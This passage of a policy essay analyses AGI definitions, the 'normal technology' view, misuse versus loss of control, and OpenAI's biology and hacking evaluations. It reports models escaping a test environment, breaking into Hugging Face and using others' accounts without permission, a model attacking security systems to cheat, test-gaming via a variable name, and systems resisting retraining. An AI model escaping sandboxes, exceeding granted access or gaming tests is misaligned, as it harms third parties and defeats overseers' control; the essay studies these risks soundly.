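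They also think OpenAI's charter definition of AGI, which is based on outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, describes the state of the world rather than a property of an AI system. Whether AI can outperform medical researchers, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. Laboratory tests of the system can't determine that, so they conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect.

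### Ability and power

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish a system's capability (its capacity to solve specified tasks correctly) from its power (its ability to change its environment). They think Amodei's definition of powerful AI mixes the two. Proving a theorem takes capability, while ordering materials or directing experiments also takes access that somebody has to grant. They expect capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, and they want companies and regulators to limit how much power AI systems get, however capable the systems are.

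This argument applies more strongly to accidents and misalignment than to misuse. A business has reason to supervise an AI agent because the agent's mistakes cost it money. A malicious user, like whoever started ChaosGPT, may want the agent to have as much power as possible.

The distinction still helps, because people can give an AI system only the power they have. A lone attacker can give it a computer, some money and a few online accounts, while a head of state can give it authority over the police. The argument is least reassuring about people who already control governments. Kapoor and Narayanan also explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

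For misuse, proponents of this view rely on a different argument. Whether a task is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A request for a persuasive email might come from a marketing department or from a criminal who wants the reader's password, and the email might be the same in both cases. Proponents would therefore put the main defences where an attack would take effect, and make society more resilient (better able to withstand and adapt to harm). These defences don't require agreement on a definition of AGI. A company that makes DNA to order, for instance, can screen for dangerous sequences whether the customer got help from an AGI, a narrow tool or a textbook.

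### What they have changed their minds about

Kapoor and Narayanan revised part of their view in September 2026, after AI agents at OpenAI had got onto the internet and hacked another company. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they admitted that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to dangers that arise before a model's release. They had also underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking, because they had underplayed how uneven AI capabilities are. They now consider it plausible that AI agents will give attackers the advantage in computer security, and they want urgent action.

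They believe the incidents also support their "continuity hypothesis". The agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. If this pattern holds, small failures will give people time to prevent large ones. But the evidence is biased, because an agent that hid its tracks well would not appear in any list of incidents.

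In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan set out the latest version of this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announced a new research organisation. They chart views of AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a new capability and its effects. Many AI executives take the potential seriously but give little weight to the obstacles, and so do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who focus on slowing the technology down. People who want to protect existing jobs and institutions tend to do the reverse. The three authors place themselves among the few who take both seriously.

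They now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They still think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast capabilities improve.

Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with their critics mainly about AI systems that improve AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of self-improvement, and that the resulting models will make any list of things AI can't do irrelevant. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in 2025 that this could happen and could cause some discontinuities. But they did not think AGI would be the right warning sign, because a system might meet a definition of AGI while being far from self-improvement, or be close to self-improvement without meeting the definition.

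Kapoor and his colleagues have begun to test for it directly by asking AI agents to do open-ended research. In the first round, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. The team sees a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has advanced very fast, and long, messy tasks with no clear answer. The team plans to repeat the tests with newer models, which is necessary because such results go out of date within months.

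### Adoption since AGI was declared

The adoption figures from late 2026 mostly fit the normal-technology view. Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) show that a quarter of US businesses use AI, with the share above 60% among computing and publishing firms, and that use at work is rising gradually. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported an effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

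There was also no obvious disruption after Brockman welcomed the "AGI era" in September, which is what *AGI is not a milestone* predicted for a declaration of AGI. US unemployment was 4.0% in November, according to HRD America. OpenAI did take unusual precautions with Astra, but because of the model's hacking ability, not because of any claim about AGI.

Three months is a short time, though, and declaring that AGI has arrived is weak evidence that it has. If Astra falls short of AGI, as it does by the charter's definition, then the calm autumn shows that calling it AGI had little effect, but it is not evidence of what AGI itself would do.

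Forecasts are a harder test for this view. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. AI experts underestimated it, and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, did worse. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that AI would reach 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

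That result concerns ability, and Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that their view never required ability to grow slowly. The revenue figures are harder for them to explain. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Revenue comes from customers, so some adoption was also faster than expected. That adoption may be concentrated in a few industries, which would explain why the survey figures are modest.

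### Attackers don't wait for the rest of the economy

The journalist Derek Thompson asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026) whether AI is normal. He accepted the argument about slow economic change but rejected the one about safety. In his view, AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because it can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers did not expect.

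Kapoor and Narayanan replied later that month in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, where they conceded that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their argument about misuse relies instead on whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more (the offence-defence balance) and on how resilient society can become.

This concession matters because most of the evidence for gradual change is about organisations. A hospital that wants to use an AI agent has to buy it, test it, train its staff and satisfy its regulators, while a criminal gang can start using one the same day. Kapoor and Narayanan have long argued that the gap between what AI can do and what it can do reliably is a barrier to useful products. An online shop would lose its customers if its AI sent one order in five to the wrong address, but a fraudster whose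 AI fails with one target in five can still defraud the other four.

A few early adopters can also matter much more in crime than in business. If five of a country's 100 equally active gangs adopt an AI tool that lets them attack 100 times as many targets, total attacks rise from 100 units to 595, almost a sixfold increase, although the other 95 gangs have changed nothing. If 5% of ordinary firms adopted the same tool, few of them could grow a hundredfold because, unlike attackers, they would need willing customers.

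Slow adoption of AI reassures economists about jobs, but it can make misuse worse, because defenders are often organisations. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as places with too little protection. The longer these institutions take to adopt better defences, the longer attackers have an advantage over them.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best rejoinder is that attackers face obstacles too. A biological attack still requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from instructions. In the five-stage model of an attack, one such obstacle was enough to keep the chance of success low. Similarly, thieves who break into a bank's computers still have to move the money without getting caught.

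These obstacles are real, but they vary a lot between crimes, from large for a nuclear weapon to small for a fake email. They are also obstacles to misuse in the physical world and have little to do with how AI spreads through the economy, so a graph of business adoption can't show how large they are.

### Smooth ability and smooth harm

*AGI is not a milestone* denies that AGI marks a "discontinuity in the properties or impacts of AI systems". This denial combines two claims: that abilities grow smoothly, with no jump at the point people call AGI, and that effects, including harm, grow smoothly too. The second claim does not follow from the first, though people often treat it as if it did.

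A computer worm shows why. Let *R* be the average number of other machines that each infected machine infects at the start of an outbreak. If *R* is below 1, the worm dies out after infecting about 1/(1 − *R*) machines. If *R* is above 1, it can keep spreading until it runs short of vulnerable machines. The share *z* that it eventually infects is then given by a standard equation from the study of epidemics:

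*z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*)

Suppose that a million machines are equally vulnerable and that AI gradually makes worms better at getting into them.

| *R* | Machines infected in one outbreak |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1.1 | About 176,000 |
| 1.2 | About 314,000 |
| 1.5 | About 583,000 |

The last three figures cover only outbreaks that take hold, since some die out early by chance. Real defenders would patch machines as the worm spread, which would lower the totals. Even so, the harm jumps as the worm's ability rises gradually. Raising *R* from 0.8 to 0.9 adds five machines, while raising it from 0.9 to 1.1 adds more than 175,000.

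Gradually falling costs can produce a similar jump. Suppose one target in 200 pays an extortionist $10,000, so an attempt earns $50 on average. An attempt costs $120 this year, and better AI cuts that by a third each year, to $80, then $53, then $36. For the first three years the crime loses money and few people attempt it. In the fourth year it becomes profitable against every similar target at once.

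Kapoor and Narayanan's own history of computer security includes a jump of this kind. They write that worms briefly but completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders when they first spread through networks, and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. By then, computers and networks had been improving for years without any single invention comparable to AGI.

The same history also shows that ability can jump sharply without a jump in harm. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws at a scale no human could match. Because defenders had the tools too, and knew their own systems better, the tools came to be used mainly for defense. Harm depends on both attackers and defenders, and measuring the AI system alone covers only part of one side.

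These examples are consistent with one half of the normal-technology view, that AGI may well be the wrong place to look for a threshold. The worm becomes dangerous when *R* passes 1, whether or not the AI behind it is general. Better patching or a change in how many machines run the same software could move that point. But misuse could still have other thresholds. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument from slow adoption can't rule them out, because they accept that attackers skip that process.

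The examples also show that the continuity hypothesis is only partly reassuring. An investigator who counted only infected machines would see outbreaks of two, five and ten, and might reasonably conclude that worms were a nuisance, even though *R* was approaching 1. Small incidents are a useful warning only if investigators ask how close each one came to spreading widely.

### Harm that accumulates

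Some harm needs neither AGI nor a new dangerous ability. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two paths to catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk: Decisive and Accumulative*. On the decisive path, an extremely capable AI system causes one overwhelming event, such as a takeover. On the accumulative path, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption build up and weaken society until it collapses from a shock it could once have survived.

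Misuse of ordinary AI could contribute to this, because many small frauds can together destroy something that honest people rely on. Suppose one in 1,000 phone calls that appear to come from a bank is fake. Most customers will answer. If cheap voice cloning raises the share to one in two, sensible customers will hang up on all such calls, and the bank can no longer phone them to warn of a real theft.

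On the accumulative path, harms may build up slowly for years before a sudden collapse. This makes the hypothesis hard to test, since a slowly weakening society may look much like one that is coping. The hypothesis also assumes that people do not repair the damage as they go, which they often do. Martin, who considered gradual social decay mostly survivable, would presumably expect more repair than Kasirzadeh's hypothesis allows.

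Some sceptics think talk of AGI distracts from harms like these. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (September 2026), Amber Sinha of Tech Policy Press describes both the panic over rogue AI and the utopian hype as broken metaphors that misdirect public concern and distort policy. By Sinha's count, fear about AI safety has taken over public debate at least once a year since an open letter in 2023 called for a pause in large AI experiments.

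A warning that returns every year may be a false alarm, or the danger may be growing every year, and we can't tell which from the repetition alone. Sinha's point about attention is stronger. Kapoor and Narayanan's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) notes that AI companions and "AI psychosis", a harmful effect of chatbots that flatter their users, surprised most observers. Those chatbots were far from AGI by most definitions, and the harm came from how people and the technology affected each other, which nobody could have predicted from a list of the models' abilities.

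## The view that AGI blurs the line between misuse and loss of control

A criminal has to steer a tool from start to finish but can give an agent a goal and leave. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk based on research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) argues that this makes misuse and misalignment hard to tell apart. One agent might break into a bank because its owner told it to, and another because its training went wrong, yet both might take the same steps. The two cases would differ only in how they began, and Ngo doubts that this is the best basis for classifying dangers.

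### What the two problems share

Ngo points out that preventing misuse and preventing loss of control involve much of the same technical work. A company that monitors its AI agents for bad behaviour needs many of the tools it would use to monitor its customers. A misaligned model that behaves well for months and then starts behaving badly resembles a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone planted during training. In both cases, researchers have to find the inputs that set off the change. Secret messages between AI systems also resemble jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, because in each case an input leads a model to do something bad.

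Ngo thinks that, for governments, who the actor is matters more than whether the problem is misuse or misalignment. States have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, though people usually discuss these weapons as a danger from terrorists. The danger from terrorists is a reason to restrict open-weight models. But a state will have capable AI whatever anyone publishes, so a government worried about other states might want more open models to help with defence. Misalignment varies in the same way, since a misaligned system on one isolated server is a different problem from the same system running throughout an army.

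Ngo therefore proposes a single category, the "misaligned coalition", for any group of humans and AI systems that tries to grab power illegitimately. Outsiders would not need to know whether the humans or the AI systems were in charge. The category fits a coup in which a president relies on AI advisers, because the people resisting it have to do much the same things either way. It fits a lone attacker less well, because someone who wants to kill strangers may not want power.

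Some disasters are neither misuse nor loss of control. *Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) describes AI that gives a group of people what they want at the expense of distant or future resources that they don't own or care about. The system does as it is told, and nobody involved is trying to cause a disaster. *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* compares most of the existential risk from AI to climate change, and says it is likely to come from reckless or negligent deployment.

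### The Hugging Face incident

A recent case showed how similar misuse and loss of control can look to a victim. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The company reported the incident to the police, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) calls whoever was responsible "the attacker". Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but still did not know which model the agent ran on. It considered both a jailbroken commercial model and an unrestricted open-weight model possible.

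Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability. The models got out of the closed test environment, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. They also used accounts on four other services without permission. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) states that no human directed the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that, a day before this disclosure, OpenAI had described another escape, in which a pre-release model left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

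The incident supports Ngo's argument only from the victim's perspective. Hugging Face could not infer intent from thousands of recorded actions, but OpenAI could because it knew what it had asked the models to do.

Even from the inside, though, the case was only partly one of misalignment. OpenAI's staff had told the models to attack software, though only within the test, and had deliberately weakened the refusals that normally stop criminals from getting such help. OpenAI later ran its own tests and concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, safeguards designed largely against malicious users would have worked even though no malicious user was involved.

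Misuse safeguards also hindered the response. When Hugging Face asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, the safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used an open-weight model on its own computers.

GPT-5.6 Sol was weaker than Astra, which falls short of most definitions of AGI. The line between misuse and misalignment can therefore start to blur well before AGI, once a system has enough autonomy. AGI would blur it further, because agents could work alone for longer and on more kinds of tasks.

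### Two routes to the same harm

In its safeguards for Astra, OpenAI treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as two routes to severe damage from hacking, and it tests for each separately. In a set of jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For unauthorised actions, it built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, which gave models a very hard task and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

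These results are uncertain in different ways. A malicious user can keep rewording a request. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model's refusals, 20 attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success, which is why OpenAI also uses filters and watches for suspicious accounts. A misaligned model could attempt something harmful during any task, including inside the company before release, though it may not be looking for a way around the safeguards. A model that makes no such attempt in 100 tests could still have a true rate of about 3%, which would matter a great deal over millions of tasks.

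The two routes can also require opposite treatment of the user. When OpenAI's misalignment monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, it may ask the user to review the action before the model continues. This check is sensible if the user is honest and the model has gone wrong, but useless if the user is the criminal.

### Whether the misuser stays in control

Aguirre, who would regulate the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, thinks that people who try to use the most advanced systems for their own ends may also lose control of them. His *Control Inversion* (2025) argues that AI gives its owners power, as a tool does, but that as it becomes more intelligent, general and above all autonomous, it will stop doing so and will "more and more absorb power". On this view, the first developer of superintelligence would not control it for long, if at all.

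The essay defines meaningful control as the ability to understand a system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. It gives three reasons people would lose this ability. A superintelligent system with different goals would outmanoeuvre them. Competition would push companies and governments to delegate more than they should. Even a perfectly loyal system would be too fast and complex to supervise.

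Aguirre illustrates the problem of speed with a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's rate. For each week the chief executive experiences, the company does almost a year of work. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of the earlier *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre uses a more extreme example, a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the bylaws required the company to do what the fern wanted, the fern would not control it in any useful sense. Aguirre expects a commander or business leader with an AGI adviser to receive good advice repeatedly, until the human's job is just to click "yes, go ahead". A dictator could end up in the same position.

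This argument is much stronger for superintelligence than for AGI. In the same chapter, Aguirre accepts that there is a case that people could manage AI at the level of human experts, since they more or less manage clever people now, but doubts that AI would stay at that level for long, because AGI could help to improve itself. How long a misuser stayed in control would then depend on how quickly the AGI improved.

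How long the misuser needs control also matters. Someone who wants to release a pathogen needs an obedient system only until the release, while a dictator needs one for decades. Aguirre's claim is therefore a better warning to people planning a coup than to terrorists. The claim does not make either plan safer for everyone else, and it will discourage only people who believe it.

### The trade-off between obedience and misuse

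If Aguirre is wrong and developers can make AGI reliably obedient, a malicious owner benefits. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines this problem for AGI that is better than humans at virtually all cognitive work, which is close to what others call superintelligence.

This view starts from an apparent dilemma, that AGI could be dangerous whether or not it is aligned. A misaligned AGI would have a reason to take power from people, because power is useful for almost any goal. An aligned AGI would do what its owners wanted, which might be to dominate everyone else. Alignment is part of what would make an AGI useful for misuse, because long criminal plans need a system that reliably follows them.

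Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider objections to the first half of the dilemma. A misaligned AGI might be satisfied with moderate power, or it might act on a collection of habits rather than maximise a single goal. They reply that a very capable system could seek power alongside its main activity, and that training might favour power-seeking habits because they are useful. They consider the argument credible but not established.

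They also deny that alignment has to increase misuse. An AGI aligned with the interests of everyone whose welfare matters would not help one group harm another. Alignment can also be partial, or fixed to people's current goals even if those goals later change. A fixed system is less useful to a plotter whose plans change, but it may also stop doing what its honest owners want. A partially aligned system could pose risks of both misuse and loss of control if it were obedient enough to carry out one catastrophic order but not enough to be safe the rest of the time.

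Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect some of the main alignment methods to make misuse easier. Developers train a model on ratings of its answers, given by people or by another model, and the same methods can teach a model to pursue harmful goals. The paper that introduced constitutional AI, one of these methods, acknowledged this. Anyone who can talk to a model can try to jailbreak it, but retraining it requires more access.

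Obedience can raise or lower the total risk, depending on how many people command the AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that a disobedient AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, while an obedient one causes a catastrophe only if someone who commands it orders one. If one person commands it, with a 1% chance of giving that order, obedience cuts the risk from 20% to 1%. If 100 people can each command it independently, each with the same 1% chance, the risk rises to 63%. The two risks are equal at about 22 people. This ignores the possibility that the other commanders would use the AGI to stop the catastrophe, but it shows why an obedient AGI needs strict limits on who commands it, even though those limits can concentrate power.

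Some measures avoid the trade-off. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that less competitive pressure, outside risk assessments, clear liability and identity checks on customers could reduce both risks, or at least one without increasing the other. They also favour research on keeping a model's behaviour stable when users try to manipulate it.

### Systems that refuse some orders

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that an AGI with the firm goal of resisting misuse would mostly succeed, because it would be more capable than the people trying to misuse it. Such an AGI might seem to avoid the trade-off, but that may depend on what happens when somebody tries to change its goal.

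| How the system behaves | Malicious customer | Malicious person able to retrain it | Honest developer who finds a fault in its goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every order | Gets help | Gets help | Can correct it |
| Refuses harmful orders but accepts retraining | Usually gets no help | Can remove the refusals | Can correct it |
| Refuses harmful orders and resists retraining | Usually gets no help | Probably fails | May be unable to correct it |

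Today's commercial models mostly belong in the middle row. They refuse some requests even from their developers' own staff, but a small amount of further training can undo this. The LessWrong post *alignment is not all you need* suggests that alignment might help against misuse if the most capable models had safeguards that nobody could remove. That would protect people from a malicious owner or a thief, but any mistake in the safeguards would also be permanent. Safety researchers often want the reverse, a "corrigible" system that lets people correct it, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that people could also repurpose such a system for harm.

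Even an ordinary refusal reduces human control, at least for the person who gave the order. Aguirre's chapter treats ChatGPT's refusal to help mix a poison as a small, possibly benign case of a machine not doing what someone asked. In this view, an AGI is either completely obedient to some human chain of command or not under control. A US Senate bill, quoted by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) in a report on loss of control for Apollo Research, similarly defines loss of control to include a system that behaves contrary to its operators' instructions. This definition is so broad that, read literally, it could cover a chatbot that refused to help someone poison another person.

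It is too strict to count every refusal as a loss of control. An accountant who won't falsify the books is not out of control, because the employer can still dismiss them. Judged by the five abilities that *Control Inversion* uses to define control, people could control a system that refused certain orders as long as they could understand it, retrain it, override it and switch it off, since the refusals would be limits that people had chosen.

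But this only moves the problem to whoever can change the limits. A company could require several independent people to approve any retraining, though this would also slow honest corrections. A system that accepts retraining only from the right people is probably the best compromise, but it relies on institutions as much as on the model.

### Why intent still matters

Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment because the two call for different remedies, and this is the best reply to Ngo. For misalignment, they start with better training and oversight. Monitoring and access control, which they also use against misuse, are a second line of defence in case the training fails. Ngo is right about the overlap in that second line, but the training has a different purpose. Limits on customers could not have stopped the Hugging Face incident, because no customer was involved. A model that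 never exceeds its instructions is still dangerous if the instructions are criminal.

Some restrictions help with both misuse and loss of control. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting where an AI system is deployed, what it can access and what it may do. For example, a hospital can prevent its scheduling agent from controlling medical equipment, regardless of why the agent might misbehave. If the user may be malicious, someone else has to enforce the restrictions.

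Deterrence is another reason to keep the distinction. A person may give up a plan for fear of prison, but there is little reason to expect the same of a misaligned model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that social conditions affect misuse more than they affect a sudden takeover, because misuse depends on people's motives, their resources and how closely others watch them. Laws and customs would have little influence on a sufficiently powerful model that was trying to disempower humanity. Governments can still deter developers by making them pay for harm that their models cause.

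Separate categories also help keep policymakers from neglecting misalignment. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, finds that policymakers increasingly understand misuse and have started to address it, but know less about misalignment. If they merged the two, they might assume that rules aimed at criminals also covered misalignment.

The distinction between misuse and loss of control matters most for assigning blame. Courts generally treat intentional harm more severely than carelessness. A criminal could exploit this by giving an autonomous agent a vague goal, such as making money quickly, and later claiming that it carried out the break-ins without being told to. The first instruction, which Ngo considers a poor basis for classifying threats, would then be the most important evidence. OpenAI had a record of what it had asked its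 models to do. If the same agents had run on an open-weight model on a private computer, investigators might never have learned whether anyone had told them to attack.

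## Biology: what narrow tools and general models each add

Biology is a good test of whether generality adds danger beyond a system's separate skills, because general and specialised AI systems are good at different parts of it. Someone making a biological weapon might need advice, such as why an experiment failed, or a design for something that doesn't exist in nature. Large language models are better at giving advice, while specialised models have led in design. If generality itself adds danger, the effect should appear when one system starts to do both.

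### Advice and design

Advice matters most to a beginner who wants to make something already known. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which scientists pick up at the bench and rarely write down. A language model can suggest what went wrong in a failed experiment from a beginner's description or photograph, which is the "technical support" that worries Amodei.

Design matters most to an expert who wants to make something new. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the chain. RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, works in the other direction by proposing shapes that might perform a function a scientist specifies, such as binding to a certain part of another molecule. Other specialised models then suggest amino-acid chains that should fold into those shapes and pick the most promising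 candidates for laboratory testing.

None of these design models can explain how to keep cells alive or why an experiment failed. Their users need to know what to ask for and how to judge the result, so a design model on its own is of little use to a novice. OpenAI's biology thresholds make a similar distinction, with "High" mainly about novices and "Critical" mainly about experts.

### General agents that operate specialised tools

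A general agent can write and run software, so it doesn't have to be good at biological design. It can run a specialised model, read the output, change the settings and try again, while its user describes the goal in ordinary language. An agent that did this well would give a novice some of the benefit of the specialised tool without the training needed to use it.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, has tested whether general models can operate specialised biological AI tools. In April 2026 it gave a pre-release model a protein-design task that involved using such tools. The model did well on tasks of this kind, though the results were less conclusive than those from tests of its knowledge. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol excelled at protein-design tasks and at rebuilding biological AI tools from scratch.

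OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes SecureBio's results from a test in which an agent has to rebuild biological AI models using only the papers that describe them. A version of Astra without refusals reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol on the same six tasks. Astra was also the first model SecureBio had tested that could, within the limits on time and computing power, generate "designable" proteins, which are ones that a real chain of amino acids could plausibly fold into.

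If an agent can rebuild a specialised tool from a paper, keeping the original tool private offers less protection. But the test doesn't show that a novice could use the rebuilt tool to cause harm. Someone still has to choose a goal, recognise a bad design, and turn a design into a physical product.

In November, OpenAI tried using general models for the design work itself. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes two rounds of laboratory tests. In the first, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their target, including at least one for each of the five. The original RFdiffusion paper reported a 19% success rate.

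The two rates come from separate studies, so they can't be compared directly. If both held for the same target, and each design had an independent chance of working, a scientist would need to test about 20 of GPT-6.2's designs, or 11 of RFdiffusion's, to have a 90% chance of at least one success. Using the general model would make the work more expensive but still possible.

In the second round, the models rewrote parts of existing antibodies, which is easier than starting from nothing. Of 182 new sequences for small antibodies, 128 bound to their targets (70%), as did 179 of 272 altered fragments of therapeutic antibodies (66%). 凤凰网 also reports that in a computer-based design test, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion and slightly less for GPT-6.2. Nobody has yet checked the internal model's designs from that test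 in a laboratory.

General models are therefore catching up with specialised ones in at least one kind of design, and the two already work well in combination. But designing a protein that binds to a target is a common step in drug research and much simpler than designing a pathogen, whose many parts have to work together inside a living host.

### How Astra did on troubleshooting

OpenAI used four tests to judge whether Astra could give novices meaningful help with known threats. It compared each score with an "indicative" mark, which guides its decision but doesn't settle it. For three of the tests, the mark is about what an expert at the 80th percentile scored. For the test of hard-to-find know-how, it is the score that the experts' most common answer to each question would get.

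| Questions | Indicative mark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 322 on virology experiments, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| 108 on errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| 60 on hard-to-find know-how | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| 156 on errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last test is probably the most informative. PhD scientists wrote up 52 procedures they had used in their own laboratories, introduced realistic mistakes and described the failed results. Astra had to find and correct each mistake. The procedures are not online, so it could not have memorised the answers, yet it beat the expert baseline by 12 percentage points.

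By OpenAI's count, Astra passed three of the four tests, but one of those passes depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. On the 60 know-how questions, Astra's score is equivalent to 38 correct answers, 10 fewer than it needed to pass. OpenAI also counts refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, because a model may be capable of a correct answer that it doesn't give, which brings the total to 54. The true figure is probably in between.

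The expert marks are also rough. Only 12 scientists took the test on unpublished procedures, so the 80th percentile depends on the scores of two or three people. OpenAI also suspects that two of the tests Astra passed are becoming too easy to distinguish between strong models. As a precaution, it treats Astra as "High", but it accepts that laboratory studies could change that conclusion.

SecureBio's own tests had similar results. Astra scored 57.8% on the virology test, the highest score SecureBio had seen, compared with an average of 22% for virologists. But it did no better than Sol on questions about human pathogens (65.9% against 66.5%) and worse on highly specialised biology (61.6% against 67.6%). These scores exclude questions the models refused to answer.

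### How Astra did on design

For the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI used four substitute tests in which the model predicted the results of real experiments, because it could not safely ask a model to design a new pathogen. Three of the tests are new and use unpublished data, so the model can't look up the answers. OpenAI also ran tests on a version of the model that does not refuse requests. Where there were two results, the table gives the better one.

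| What the model had to predict | Indicative mark | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Which altered virus shells, of a type used in gene therapy, would package their genetic material well | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| How single changes to a human protein would affect its function | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How readily certain animal viruses would enter the cells of different mammals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations would appear next in viruses that infect bacteria, and in the DNA they evolve alongside | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |

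Astra missed all four marks. Its second score, 0.40, means that it accounted for about 40% of the variation between the altered proteins. On this scale, 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

Astra made little progress over Sol. It scored 0.528 on the virus shells, compared with Sol's 0.529, and 0.45 on cell entry, compared with 0.43. Its only clear improvement was on the human protein, from 0.30 to 0.40. Yet hacking ability rose enough from Sol to Astra for OpenAI to declare Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity. General progress therefore did not clearly improve every dangerous ability. One likely reason is that a hacker can test an idea on a computer in seconds, but much of biology depends on measurements that nobody has made yet, and better reasoning can't fully replace them.

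The marks are tentative. OpenAI chose them after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says setting a mark is difficult for three of the four. Nobody knows whether a model that scored 0.40 or 0.60 on the human protein could help design a pathogen. OpenAI describes all its results as a lower bound, because longer runs, further training or better supporting software might bring out more ability.

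Such tests are easy to design badly. In one that OpenAI has retired, the model had to identify which of five similar proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one did. Some interim versions of the model inferred this from a variable name in the test's software. Astra scored 0% on the test, and Sol scored 7.6%.

Even with these doubts, the evidence supports OpenAI's decision to rate Astra "High" in biology and not "Critical", the top danger level. Brockman introduced the model with "Welcome to the AGI era", but someone who inferred from the word "AGI" that Astra could help invent a new biological weapon would have been wrong on the available evidence.

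### Newer models

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, did not change this. OpenAI again rated it "High" in biology and "Critical" in cybersecurity (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Scores fell slightly on the tests for "High" and rose slightly on those for "Critical". Mowshowitz doubts that the model deserves a "Critical" rating in biology, but is not confident of this.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) likewise found mixed changes and no "distinct step change in biological capabilities". The model scored about 61% on the virology test, three points more than its predecessor, but did worse on molecular biology and on highly specialised questions. It was very good at rebuilding biological AI tools from papers. A version without biological safeguards reached 78% to 107% of the tools' published performance, depending on the task.

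OpenAI also ran tests closer to what an attacker would need. In one, according to the description quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), two leading experts on pandemics used a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They gave it short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker with no specialist knowledge might when looking for ideas. The experts concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats.

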